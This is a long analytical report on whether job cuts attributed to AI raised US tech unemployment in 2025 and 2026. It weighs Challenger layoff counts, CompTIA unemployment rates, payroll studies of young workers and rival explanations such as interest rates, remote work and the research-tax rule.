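Several of the numbers for AI-cited cuts come from subtraction. April's, for example, is Taborda's total for the first four months, 49,135, minus the first-quarter total. CFi.CN says the November 2026 number was more than 16 times October's, so October's was at most 1,312. The remaining cuts between July and November must have come in August and September.

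AI-cited cuts more than doubled between March and May 2026, while the tech unemployment rate fell from 3.9% to 3.1%. By July the rate was 2.8%, its lowest since June 2025. It had fallen 1.1 points since March, or about 70,000 fewer unemployed tech workers. Over the same months in the four previous years, the rate rose by 0.4 points, fell by 0.4, rose by 0.2 and fell by 0.2, so no regular spring decline could explain a fall of this size.

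Some of the fall in the rate could still come from tech workers who left the labour force or moved to other occupations. CompTIA's *Technology sector adds jobs as employer demand for tech talent remains strong* (2026) reports that the rate edged down in July even though the number of people in tech occupations fell by 26,000. If the July estimates are right, few of those who left tech employment were unemployed and looking for work.

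Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes seasonal patterns. The tech unemployment rate averaged 0.7 percentage points higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2025. From April to August it averaged 3.08%, compared with 3.12% in the same months of 2025. AI-cited cuts rose from at most 17,375 in the first nine months of 2025 to 85,068 in four months of 2026. The year-on-year increase in unemployment that had made the March figures look alarming therefore disappeared as AI-cited cuts peaked.

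Comparing five-month averages is more reliable than comparing single months, although the gain is limited because the monthly samples overlap. The margin of error for the difference is probably between 0.3 and 0.7 points. An increase of 1.2 points, the most the April to July cuts could have caused, would have been visible unless something else had lowered the rate by about as much. The middle estimate, an increase of 0.2 points, would have been too small to detect.

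Something else is unlikely to have lowered the rate by that much. If AI-cited cuts had added 1.2 points by July, the rate without them would have been about 1.6%. The rate was that low in only four of the 50 months from April 2021 to May 2025, all before February 2023, when companies were hiring tech workers much more eagerly. If the cuts had added half a point, the July rate without them would have been 2.3%, which is easier to reconcile with the data. Seth Robinson of CompTIA said in the April release that the pressures on tech occupations in 2025 "appear to be easing", and an improving market could have hidden an effect of that size.

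The fall in tech unemployment doesn't show that job cuts attributed to AI are harmless or helpful. With eight months of data, two series can easily move in opposite directions by chance, and they could also share a cause. A technology company spending more on AI may cut jobs in some departments while its suppliers and customers hire developers, which would raise announced cuts and lower tech unemployment.

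### The peaks of October 2025 and May 2026

The autumn of 2025 seemed to fit the argument that AI layoffs raise tech unemployment. Employers cited AI for 31,039 cuts in October, and the tech unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, one percentage point higher than in August. In *Mixed messages on jobs end the year* (Higgins, 2025), CompTIA's chief research officer, Tim Herbert, mentioned companies' layoff announcements when discussing the November figures. He also said job seekers were describing a tougher hiring environment.

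The timing is less convincing on closer inspection. CompTIA's *Latest employment data reflects drag on tech hiring* (2025) described the rise to 4.0% as slight. The government shutdown prevented BLS from conducting the October survey, so that rise must be measured from September. Much of the rise since August had therefore happened before employers announced the October cuts. Those cuts could have added at most about 0.45 points, and only if everyone affected was a US tech worker who left without notice. The rate fell to 3.3% in December, when workers given 60 days' notice would have started to appear in the survey.

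After the larger peak in layoff announcements in May 2026, the tech unemployment rate was 2.9% in June, 2.8% in July and 3.1% in August. Only the August rise fits the delay between an announcement and a dismissal. Channel Dive reported that CompTIA suggested layoffs disclosed in recent months might explain why tech industry employment fell by about 14,700 in August. But the number of people in tech occupations across the economy grew by 86,000 that month, and the unemployment rate was only 0.1 points higher than a year before.

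These August figures are consistent with other employers hiring people whom technology companies had let go. They don't prove it, because neither survey follows a worker from one job to the next, and a monthly gain of 86,000 is well within the normal noise of the occupation series. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the job site Glassdoor, told Channel Dive that job opportunities at technology companies themselves were probably worse than in the 2008 crisis, and that employment in the sector had fallen 4% from its 2022 peak.

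Many dismissed workers therefore do become unemployed and stay unemployed long enough for the survey to count them. About two-thirds of unemployed people in professional occupations are still unemployed a month later, and former information workers often search for much longer. But for job cuts to produce a rising tech unemployment rate, people must become unemployed faster than others leave unemployment, and from April to August 2026 they did not. It is less clear where the dismissed workers went. Some may have left tech for worse jobs, which the tech unemployment rate would not show.

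### AI-cited cuts outside technology companies

Announced job cuts were low in the autumn of 2026. US companies announced 43,281 in September and 43,994 in October, according to *美国10月挑战者企业裁员43994人* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the October total was the smallest for that month since 2023. AI accounted for only about 3% of October's cuts.

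In November, AI's share jumped to 28%, second to market and economic conditions at 33%. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quoted Andy Challenger as saying that AI "was back in a big way". Blumenfeld reported that technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts that month, so at least 14,043 of the 20,992 AI-cited cuts, about two-thirds, were at other kinds of company. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, more than in any month on record, including November 2008.

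Insurers and consumer products makers employ programmers, but most of their staff work in other occupations. CompTIA's autumn figures show no sign of a decline in tech employment. CompTIA (2026) reported 26,000 more people in tech occupations in October and 7,200 more jobs at technology companies. The headline of its November release, *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026), suggests further growth at other employers.

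The tech unemployment rate is a poor measure of the effects of the November announcements. Procter & Gamble's cuts are in manufacturing and distribution, so people who lose those jobs would mostly be counted as production and transport workers. Those groups had unemployment rates of 4.1% and 5.4% in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Dismissed claims clerks would be counted under office and administrative support, where the rate was 3.8%. All these groups have far more workers than tech does, so the same number of job losses would change their rates even less.

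## Slower hiring and other explanations for weak tech employment

A company can shrink its tech staff without dismissing anyone. Suppose it employs 1,000 developers, and 120 of them resign or retire each year. If it fills only 70 of those posts, it will have 5% fewer developers a year later. The reduction won't appear in layoff announcements, WARN notices or the JOLTS layoff count. Most of the developers who resigned have other jobs, but the 50 people the company would otherwise have hired miss out on a job there.

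AI could slow hiring in several ways. A manager whose team writes code faster with AI tools may leave a vacancy unfilled or withdraw it. A company may stop recruiting graduates because AI handles the small, well-defined tasks they used to do, such as fixing simple bugs. Employers may also put off hiring because they expect the tools to improve. Each of these costs less than a layoff and attracts less attention.

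The loss of junior jobs barely changes the tech unemployment rate, because the rate leaves out people who have never worked in tech. If employers had given another 50,000 graduates their first tech jobs, the tech labour force in March would have been 6.90 million instead of 6.85 million, and the 267,000 unemployed tech workers would have made up 3.87% of it instead of 3.90%. Slower hiring raises the rate noticeably only by making it harder for experienced tech workers to find new jobs. Evidence about junior jobs has to come from data that record workers' ages.

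### Young workers in AI-exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could automate their tasks, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

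By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10% in the other three. Together, the two changes give the shortfall in the exposed occupations:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

The exposed occupations employed 19% fewer young workers than they would have if they had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The same calculation gave 15% with data to July 2025. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The 19% is a gap between two groups of occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Total employment in the 22 to 25 age group fell by only 2%.

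The gap came from slower hiring. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than in 2022, and this rate fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If employers had been dismissing young workers because of AI, the rate should have risen in the most exposed occupations.

The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Using the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies the tasks people give to the AI model Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where AI mostly does the work and held steady or grew in those where it mostly assists.

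The first of four main objections concerns education. Employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the group most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points and leaves it only weakly significant. Something other than AI may therefore have hurt graduate jobs. However, the adjustment could also remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), whose data now run to the first half of 2026, suggests that the problem is not limited to graduates. In the occupations where exposure to AI grew most, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in three years, and the number without a bachelor's degree fell by about 15%.

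Timing is a second difficulty, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends diverged before ChatGPT's release. In their data, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The other 17 came later and need another explanation.

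National data show a much smaller effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups grew by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too little to distinguish from zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary of the August revision, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, so it may matter less for tech.

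*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) reports that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 after adjusting for each firm's overall hiring. The paper concludes that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall.

Excluding computer occupations or technology firms hardly changes the results, so a slump confined to tech can't explain them. The results also can't show how much of the slump in tech came from AI.

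### Studies of unemployment

Most studies have not found higher unemployment in occupations exposed to AI. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, compared the quarter of workers whose tasks Claude already handles most with the 30% whose tasks it barely handles. Computer programmers were the most exposed, with 75% of their tasks covered. Using the same household survey as the tech unemployment rate, Anthropic found no significant difference between the two groups in how unemployment had changed since late 2022.

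Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, although the unemployment data come from the government. A bigger limitation is that the method could detect only differences of about one percentage point or more. The tech unemployment rate rose by 0.8 points in the year to March 2026, so the method could have missed a rise of that size even across all exposed occupations.

Anthropic estimates that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start a job in an occupation exposed to AI than in 2022, though it calls the result barely statistically significant. It found no such fall among workers over 25. Some of the young people who were not hired into these occupations may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or returned to education.

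*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. It focuses on June to August, when unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Unemployment did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in summer 2026.

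That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026 but weaker evidence against a gradual decline, because the comparison years, 2022 to 2025, include most of the period when the gap in the ADP data was widening.

Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the wider evidence as mixed, with little effect on total employment but signs of harm to junior workers. These findings are compatible because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their hiring would barely change employment across all ages.

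### Computer science graduates

The New York Fed publishes unemployment rates by degree subject, which include graduates who have never had a tech job. The rate was 7% for recent computer science graduates, the fifth highest of 73 subjects, and 7.8% for recent computer engineering graduates, according to Ngo (2026) in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*. The New York Fed defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree.

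The figures by subject were published in 2026 but use 2024 data, so they can't show any effect of the AI-cited cuts of 2025 and 2026. Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* criticised the attention given to an earlier edition, in which the rates were 6.1% for computer science and 7.5% for computer engineering. A single year's survey contains few unemployed graduates in any one subject, so a change of 0.9 points between editions may mean little.

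The bank's figures for all recent graduates are more current. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a report by the news site Fingerlakes1, gives an unemployment rate of 3.6% for March 2019, 5.6% for March 2026 and 5.2% for the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, the share of graduates working in jobs that don't usually require a degree rose slightly to 42.5%. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts towards that share and not as unemployed.

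### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (reported in Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). The actual number is about 31.9 million, so the shortfall is between 4% and 5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

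The researchers say that employers are failing to hire the missing workers, not laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

The estimated shortfall of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued, and the researchers accept that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the shortfall. The end of the boom explains the fall since 2023 better than it explains the shortfall, because it should have returned employment to the earlier trend, not well below it, unless employers cut too far. The estimate also covers many occupations outside tech.

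### Rival explanations

Employers of all kinds hired fewer young people into AI-exposed occupations, and tech unemployment rose from about 2% in 2022 and 2023 to 3.9% in March 2026. The explanations below have different implications for each trend.

| Cause | When hiring should weaken | Who should be affected most | When hiring should recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic over-hiring | From 2022 | Companies that expanded fastest | Once staffing returns to its earlier trend |
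| Higher interest rates | From 2022 | Companies that depend on borrowing or investors | After rates fall |
| Tax on research spending | From 2022 or 2023 | US software developers and researchers | From the second half of 2025 |
| Offshoring | Gradually | Jobs that people can do from abroad | Only if foreign workers lose their cost advantage |
| Economic uncertainty | When the outlook worsens | New entrants in all occupations | When the outlook improves |
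| Remote work | From 2020 | Young people in jobs done remotely | If staff return to offices |
| AI | From 2023, increasingly | Junior workers whose tasks AI automates | Only if AI creates enough new work |

**Pandemic over-hiring** is a strong explanation for weak tech employment. Companies recruited heavily in 2020 and 2021, when demand for online services surged, and then had more staff than they needed. Seth Robinson of CompTIA told CIO Dive (2026) that some "rightsizing" was inevitable after so much hiring, and that large technology companies still employed more people than in those years. Over-hiring could explain much of the rise in tech unemployment after 2022, but not why young workers kept losing ground in AI-exposed occupations outside tech until 2026.

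**Higher interest rates** are hard to separate from the effect of AI because the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Young software companies often spend investors' money for years before they make a profit, and higher rates make that money scarcer. But occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, and their estimate remained almost unchanged. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect of rates on office work. The gap also continued to widen after rates had started to fall.

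The **tax treatment of research spending** affects developers most directly. Until 2022, US companies could deduct software development costs from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction over five years for work in the United States and 15 years for work abroad, with only half a year's share in the first year. A company that paid US developers $1 million could deduct only $100,000 that year. If it had just broken even, it would owe tax on $900,000, which comes to $189,000 at the 21% federal rate.

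Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but not for research abroad. This made American developers cheaper to employ from 2025 onwards, which could explain the fall in tech unemployment after March 2026. Lower interest rates could also explain it, and the unemployment figures don't show which was responsible. The original rule and its repeal both applied equally to 23-year-old and 45-year-old developers. The rule also gave companies little reason to hire fewer receptionists or bank tellers, whose jobs are also exposed to AI.

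**Offshoring** could reduce US tech employment for years without a recession. Companies that learned to manage remote staff in the pandemic can replace Americans who leave with workers in lower-wage countries. The ADP data include only US workers, so they can't show whether this happened, but they allow an indirect test. Offshoring should have little effect on jobs that people must do in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even in occupations unsuited to remote work, employment growth for young workers was weaker where AI exposure was higher.

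**Economic uncertainty** is the strongest alternative to AI as an explanation for the difference between age groups. Nervous employers stop hiring before they lay anyone off, which hurts people without jobs most. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that this happened to graduates. Hiring was low across industries, including those that employ few graduates, whereas AI should have affected some industries much more than others. The information industry, which has lost jobs and is supposedly more exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

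A general hiring freeze might also hit occupations exposed to AI harder because many of their workers start at 22 or later, after college. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. Uncertainty doesn't obviously explain why young workers do worse where AI automates tasks than where it assists people.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), a post by New York Fed economists on the bank's Liberty Street Economics research blog, estimates that **remote work** explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Managers find it harder to train new staff at a distance, so they prefer experienced ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that unemployment among young graduates in jobs suited to remote work, including software development, rose by about one percentage point between 2017–2019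 and 2022–2024. It fell slightly among older workers in those fields, and hardly any gap opened between age groups in jobs done in person.

The remote-work explanation accounts for the age pattern and starts early enough to fit the timing. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and unemployment in 2026. But the New York Fed's comparison ends in 2024, and adjusting for remote work reduces the gap in the ADP data only from 18 points to 15.

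AI remains the best single explanation for the first of the two puzzles, because it predicts the differences by age and by type of use, and a gap that keeps widening. Remote work and a general reluctance to hire probably contributed. Most of the rise in tech unemployment, the second puzzle, had happened by March 2025, and that timing fits over-hiring, interest rates and the tax change at least as well as it fits AI.

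### Tech job postings

CompTIA's job-posting figures seem inconsistent with a collapse in demand. Employers had about 537,000 active tech postings in March 2026, 575,000 in April and 603,000 in July. CompTIA (2026) then reported that demand reached a three-year high in September. That puts demand above its level of late 2023, but not necessarily back at the peak of the hiring boom.

A job posting shows that an employer advertised a job, but not that the employer filled it or still wants to. One posting can cover several positions, and a company may leave a posting online to collect applications for later. AI may have made postings a less reliable sign of hiring by making them easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

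The active total also includes vacancies from earlier months. April's total contained 271,483 new postings, and CompTIA counted almost 260,000 in July, a fall of about 4%. Subtracting the new postings from the totals shows that older ones rose from about 304,000 to 343,000, which accounts for all of the 5% increase in the total. Employers may have kept these advertisements open because they couldn't find suitable people or were in no hurry to hire.

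Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that the number of postings per hire in July was 264% higher than a year earlier, or about 3.6 times as high. That figure is not specific to tech, but if tech saw a similar increase, a 12% rise in active postings between March and July could have accompanied a fall in hiring.

Still, the postings are evidence that demand improved. New tech postings reached a three-year high in April, so older advertisements can't account for the whole recovery. The difference in postings between the most and least AI-exposed occupations narrowed from 40% in July to 29% by September, according to Revelio Labs. AI also creates some demand for workers. CompTIA found that more than 275,000 active postings in January asked for AI skills, from building AI systems to using them in ordinary work.

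The total number of job postings is a poor measure of demand for junior workers, because an employer that replaces five advertisements for graduates with five for senior engineers leaves the total unchanged.

### Did layoffs raise the tech unemployment rate?

The fourth premise of the argument from job cuts to tech unemployment is that the rise in the rate is real and comes from layoffs. Over the year to March 2026 the rise was probably real. Its cause could be either more people becoming unemployed or unemployed people taking longer to find work. When the market is steady, the two are related as follows:

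unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

Here *s* is the share of employed tech workers who become unemployed each month, and *f* is the share of unemployed tech workers who stop being unemployed each month. If *f* is one third, as in professional occupations in 2025, an unemployment rate of 3.1% implies that *s* is about 1.07%. Layoffs alone could raise the rate to 3.9% by increasing *s* to 1.35%, or about 19,000 more people becoming unemployed each month. Slower hiring alone could raise it by the same amount by reducing *f* from 33% to 26%.

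AI-cited cuts were too few to account for the extra 19,000. Employers announced at most about 82,000 such cuts from April 2025 to March 2026, or 6,900 a month. Even if every cut had left a US tech worker unemployed, they would have accounted for little more than a third of the increase. If 42% of the cuts affected tech workers and three-quarters of those workers were in the United States, they accounted for about a ninth.

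The available evidence suggests that slow hiring, more than other layoffs, made up the difference. In the ADP data, fewer people were leaving or losing their jobs than in 2022, in every age group and at every level of AI exposure. In March, an unusually large share of unemployed information workers had been out of work for months. CompTIA's count of net tech employment fell by 0.3% in 2025, about 34,000 jobs, a drop small enough that unfilled vacancies could explain it.

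None of this evidence directly measures how many tech workers moved into and out of unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study that found tentative signs of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California. Layoffs probably contributed to the rise in tech unemployment, but the case that they explain most of it is weak. AI may have had a larger effect through jobs that employers never filled, but neither Challenger's count nor the tech unemployment rate would show that AI was the cause.

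## Whether the tech and national job markets are converging

The last claim in the argument from job cuts to tech unemployment is that tech workers are losing their advantage over other workers, or in other words, that the tech and national job markets are converging. Convergence can mean three things, and the evidence differs for each.

### Three meanings of convergence

Convergence can mean that the tech unemployment rate is moving closer to the national rate, that the two rates rise and fall together, or that tech workers are as likely as other workers to become unemployed and to find a job afterwards.

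The gap between the tech and national unemployment rates shrank between March 2025 and March 2026 because tech unemployment rose while national unemployment hardly changed. The gap can therefore narrow even when the two rates aren't moving together. It can also stay the same when they are, for example if both rise by one point.

Equal unemployment rates don't imply equal risk either. Suppose that each month 1% of the employed people in one group become unemployed, and 24% of its unemployed people stop being unemployed. In another group the shares are 2% and 48%. Both groups have the same unemployment rate:

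1 ÷ (1 + 24) = 2 ÷ (2 + 48) = 4%

Workers in the group with the higher shares become unemployed twice as often but stay unemployed for about two months instead of four. Equal risk is therefore the strictest kind of convergence, because if tech workers had the same chances as everyone else of becoming and staying unemployed, their unemployment rate would eventually match too.

### The tech gap month by month

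In the table, the gap is only approximate where the national rate is seasonally adjusted.

| Month | Tech rate | National rate | National rate seasonally adjusted? | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 3.0% | 3.9% | No | 0.9 |
| March 2025 | 3.1% | 4.2% | No | 1.1 |
| August 2025 | 3.0% | 4.3% | Yes | About 1.3 |
| November 2025 | 4.0% | 4.6% | Yes | About 0.6 |
| December 2025 | 3.3% | 4.4% | Yes | About 1.1 |
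| February 2026 | 3.8% | 4.7% | No | 0.9 |
| March 2026 | 3.9% | 4.3% | No | 0.4 |
| June 2026 | 2.9% | 4.2% | Yes | About 1.3 |
| July 2026 | 2.8% | 4.1% | Yes | About 1.3 |
| August 2026 | 3.1% | 4.1% | Yes | About 1.0 |

The gap between the tech and national unemployment rates shrank by 0.7 percentage points in the year to March 2026. Measured from March 2024, when the gap was 0.9 points, it shrank by 0.5. The March figures come from the same monthly Bureau of Labor Statistics table, and rounding alone could make each gap wrong by up to 0.1 points.

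The gap between the national and tech unemployment rates narrowed from 0.9 to 0.4 percentage points between February and March 2026, but this is misleading because most of the change was the usual improvement between winter and spring. The national rate fell by 0.4 points before seasonal adjustment but by only 0.1 after it, while the tech rate rose by just 0.1 points.

The gap may have been equally small in November 2025. CIO Dive reported a seasonally adjusted national rate of 4.6% for that month, the highest in four years, but the unadjusted rate tends to be lower in autumn. For October 2015, for example, MyVisaJobs' *October 2015* gives an adjusted rate of 5.0% and an unadjusted rate of 4.8%. A similar difference in November 2025 would make the gap about 0.4 points, the same as in March 2026. In December, according to CompTIA, tech unemployment fell to 3.3% against a national 4.4%. The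 same correction would give a gap of about 0.9 points, so the November narrowing largely disappeared within a month.

The gap between tech and national unemployment widened again after March 2026. The adjusted national rate was 4.3% in March and 4.2% in June. If it stayed in that range between those months, the gap was about 0.8 points in April, when tech unemployment was 3.5%, and 1.1 points in May, when tech unemployment was 3.1%. By June the gap was about 1.3 points.

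Some press reports make the July gap look even larger. *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, compares the 2.8% tech rate with a national rate of 4.3%, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put the seasonally adjusted national rate at 4.1%. The 4.1% rate is the safer choice because the article's figure for July job losses, 73,000, also differs from BLS's first estimate of 23,000. The 4.3% figure could still be the unadjusted rate, which tends to exceed the adjusted one in summer, when many students look for work. If so, it would be the right one to use, and the gap would be 1.5 points.

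The most recent year-over-year comparison is for August, when the gap was about 1.0 points in 2026 and 1.3 in 2025. Seasonal effects should be similar in both years, so tech workers' advantage was probably still a little smaller than a year before, although the difference is well within sampling error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the unadjusted national rate at 3.9% for October 2026, so the tech gap that month was wider than in March if tech unemployment was below 3.5%.

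There is one more mismatch between the two rates. The national rate includes people who have never worked, and the tech rate doesn't. Without the 610,000 people who had no work experience, the national rate for March 2026 would be:

(7,337,000 − 610,000) ÷ (170,600,000 − 610,000) ≈ 4.0%

Among people who had worked before, the tech unemployment rate was therefore only about 0.1 percentage points below the national rate in March 2026, compared with about 0.7 a year earlier. The same correction to the adjusted national figures gives a gap of about 0.6 points in August 2026 and 0.9 in August 2025.

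### The gap since 2000

Annual averages are more reliable than single months and need no seasonal adjustment. The 2000 to 2004 figures come from Infoplease's *Unemployment Rate by Occupation, 2000–2004, and by Sex, 2004* (2020), which copies Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data but mislabels the 2003 column as 2002. The 2025 figures come from the BLS's *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*.

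| Year | National rate | Tech rate | Tech gap | Management and professional rate | Tech rate minus management and professional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.8 | 1.8% | +0.4 |
| 2003 | 6.0% | 5.5% | 0.5 | 3.1% | +2.4 |
| 2004 | 5.5% | 4.2% | 1.3 | 2.7% | +1.5 |
| 2022 | 3.6% | 1.9% | 1.7 | 2.0% | −0.1 |
| 2023 | 3.6% | 2.1% | 1.5 | 2.0% | +0.1 |
| 2024 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 1.2 | 2.3% | +0.5 |
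| 2025 | 4.3% | 3.3% | 1.0 | 2.5% | +0.8 |

BLS changed its classification of occupations in 2020, so the earlier years are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

Tech workers lost most of their advantage over the wider workforce once before, after the dot-com crash. Many internet companies failed when share prices collapsed from 2000, and by 2003 tech unemployment was only 0.5 points below the national rate, a gap as small as March 2026's. The gap grew to 1.3 points the next year and was 2.5 points by October 2014, when national unemployment was 5.5% and tech unemployment was 3.0%.

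The recent narrowing differs from the one in 2003, when national unemployment was high after a recession. In March 2026 national unemployment was 4.3%, close to its level in 2000. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unemployment rates of all workers and workers in computer and mathematical occupations*, a chart covering 2000 to 2011, puts tech unemployment at around 2% when the economy is at full employment and the national rate is between 4% and 5%. By that standard, the gap should have been at least two points in 2025, but it was one point. The gap was below two points even in 2022, when tech companies were still hiring eagerly, because national unemployment was unusually low.

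The gap shrank every year from 2022 to 2025, by 0.7 points in total. This narrowing was probably real, because the margin of error for the difference between two annual gaps is likely between 0.3 and 0.6 points.

The gap between the tech and national unemployment rates has often narrowed briefly and then widened again. YCharts' monthly series puts tech unemployment at 3.7% in June 2024, close to the national average of 4.0% for that year. By September it was 2.5%, after what CompTIA (2024) described as the steepest monthly fall in four years. It fell again in June 2025, from 3.4% to 2.8%, according to Recruiting Headlines' *Tech hiring activity outpaces expectations*.

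Tech and national unemployment have also moved together in the past. From 2000 to 2003, national unemployment rose by 2.0 points and tech unemployment by 3.3. The next year they fell by 0.5 and 1.3 points, and from 2022 to 2025 they rose by 0.7 and 1.4 points. Tech unemployment moved further each time. If this pattern holds, the gap between the two rates will shrink when the job market weakens and widen when it recovers, without any permanent change in tech workers' position.

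The gap between national and tech unemployment can shrink even when conditions are improving for tech workers. Between October 2014 and October 2015, it shrank from 2.5 to 2.0 points because national unemployment, which had further to fall, dropped by 0.7 points while tech unemployment dropped by only 0.2.

### Tech workers and other professionals

The national unemployment rate is a lenient benchmark for tech workers because it includes construction workers, cooks and others whose jobs are often seasonal or temporary. Most tech workers have more in common with accountants, engineers and teachers, whom BLS groups under management, professional and related occupations.

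By that standard, tech workers had no advantage to lose in 2025 or 2026. Their unemployment rate was 0.8 points above the group's in 2025 and 1.4 points above it in March 2026. The group includes tech workers themselves, which slightly understates the difference. Without them, the group's 2025 rate would be:

(1,811,000 − 228,000) ÷ (73,149,000 − 6,939,000) ≈ 2.4%

The difference for 2025 then becomes 0.9 points, and for March 2026 about 1.5.

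Tech unemployment was also usually a little higher than the group's before the pandemic. The difference was 0.4 percentage points in 2000, 0.3 in October 2014 and 0.6 in October 2015. It was 0.4 in December 2017 and zero in December 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The unusual years were 2022 and 2023, when tech workers did about as well as other professionals. So part of what tech workers have lost since then is an advantage they had only during the hiring boom.

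Tech jobs have also been less secure in downturns than most professional jobs. As the financial crisis spread between September 2007 and September 2008, national unemployment rose by 1.5 percentage points, while management and professional unemployment rose by 0.7, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. After the dot-com crash, tech unemployment rose more than national unemployment did.

In March 2026, tech unemployment was the highest of any professional group. It was also slightly above the rate for office and administrative support staff, at 3.8%.

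| Professional group | March 2025 | March 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech | 3.1% | 3.9% | +0.8 |
| Life, physical and social science | 2.5% | 3.1% | +0.6 |
| Education, training and libraries | 1.8% | 2.7% | +0.9 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 5.9% | 2.7% | −3.2 |
| Architecture and engineering | 1.5% | 2.2% | +0.7 |
| Community and social service | 2.3% | 1.6% | −0.7 |
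| Legal | 1.3% | 1.5% | +0.2 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 1.6% | 1.3% | −0.3 |

Unemployment rose slightly more in education than in tech, and slightly less in architecture and engineering. The average for all professional occupations stayed at 2.4% mainly because the rate in the arts fell by more than half, a drop so large that some of it is probably sampling error. An explanation specific to tech, such as programmers losing work to AI, would not account for the rise among teachers and librarians.

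The gap between tech unemployment and unemployment in management and professional occupations narrowed after March, mostly in May. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Rate* (2026), a monthly series for management and professional occupations, the group's rate was 2.7% in January and February, 2.5% in March, 2.2% in April and 2.5% in May. The tech rate was higher by 0.9 points in January, 1.1 in February, 1.4 in March, 1.3 in April and 0.6 in May. Tech unemployment fell by 0.4 points in April, but the gap barely narrowed because the group's rate fell by 0.3.

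For the summer, a rough substitute is the seasonally adjusted unemployment rate for workers aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, which was 2.7% in June, July and August. The tech rate was higher by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 points in those months. The gap had been 0.3 points in August 2025. Tech workers were therefore still slightly more likely to be unemployed than graduates in general, but the gap was not clearly wider than a year before.

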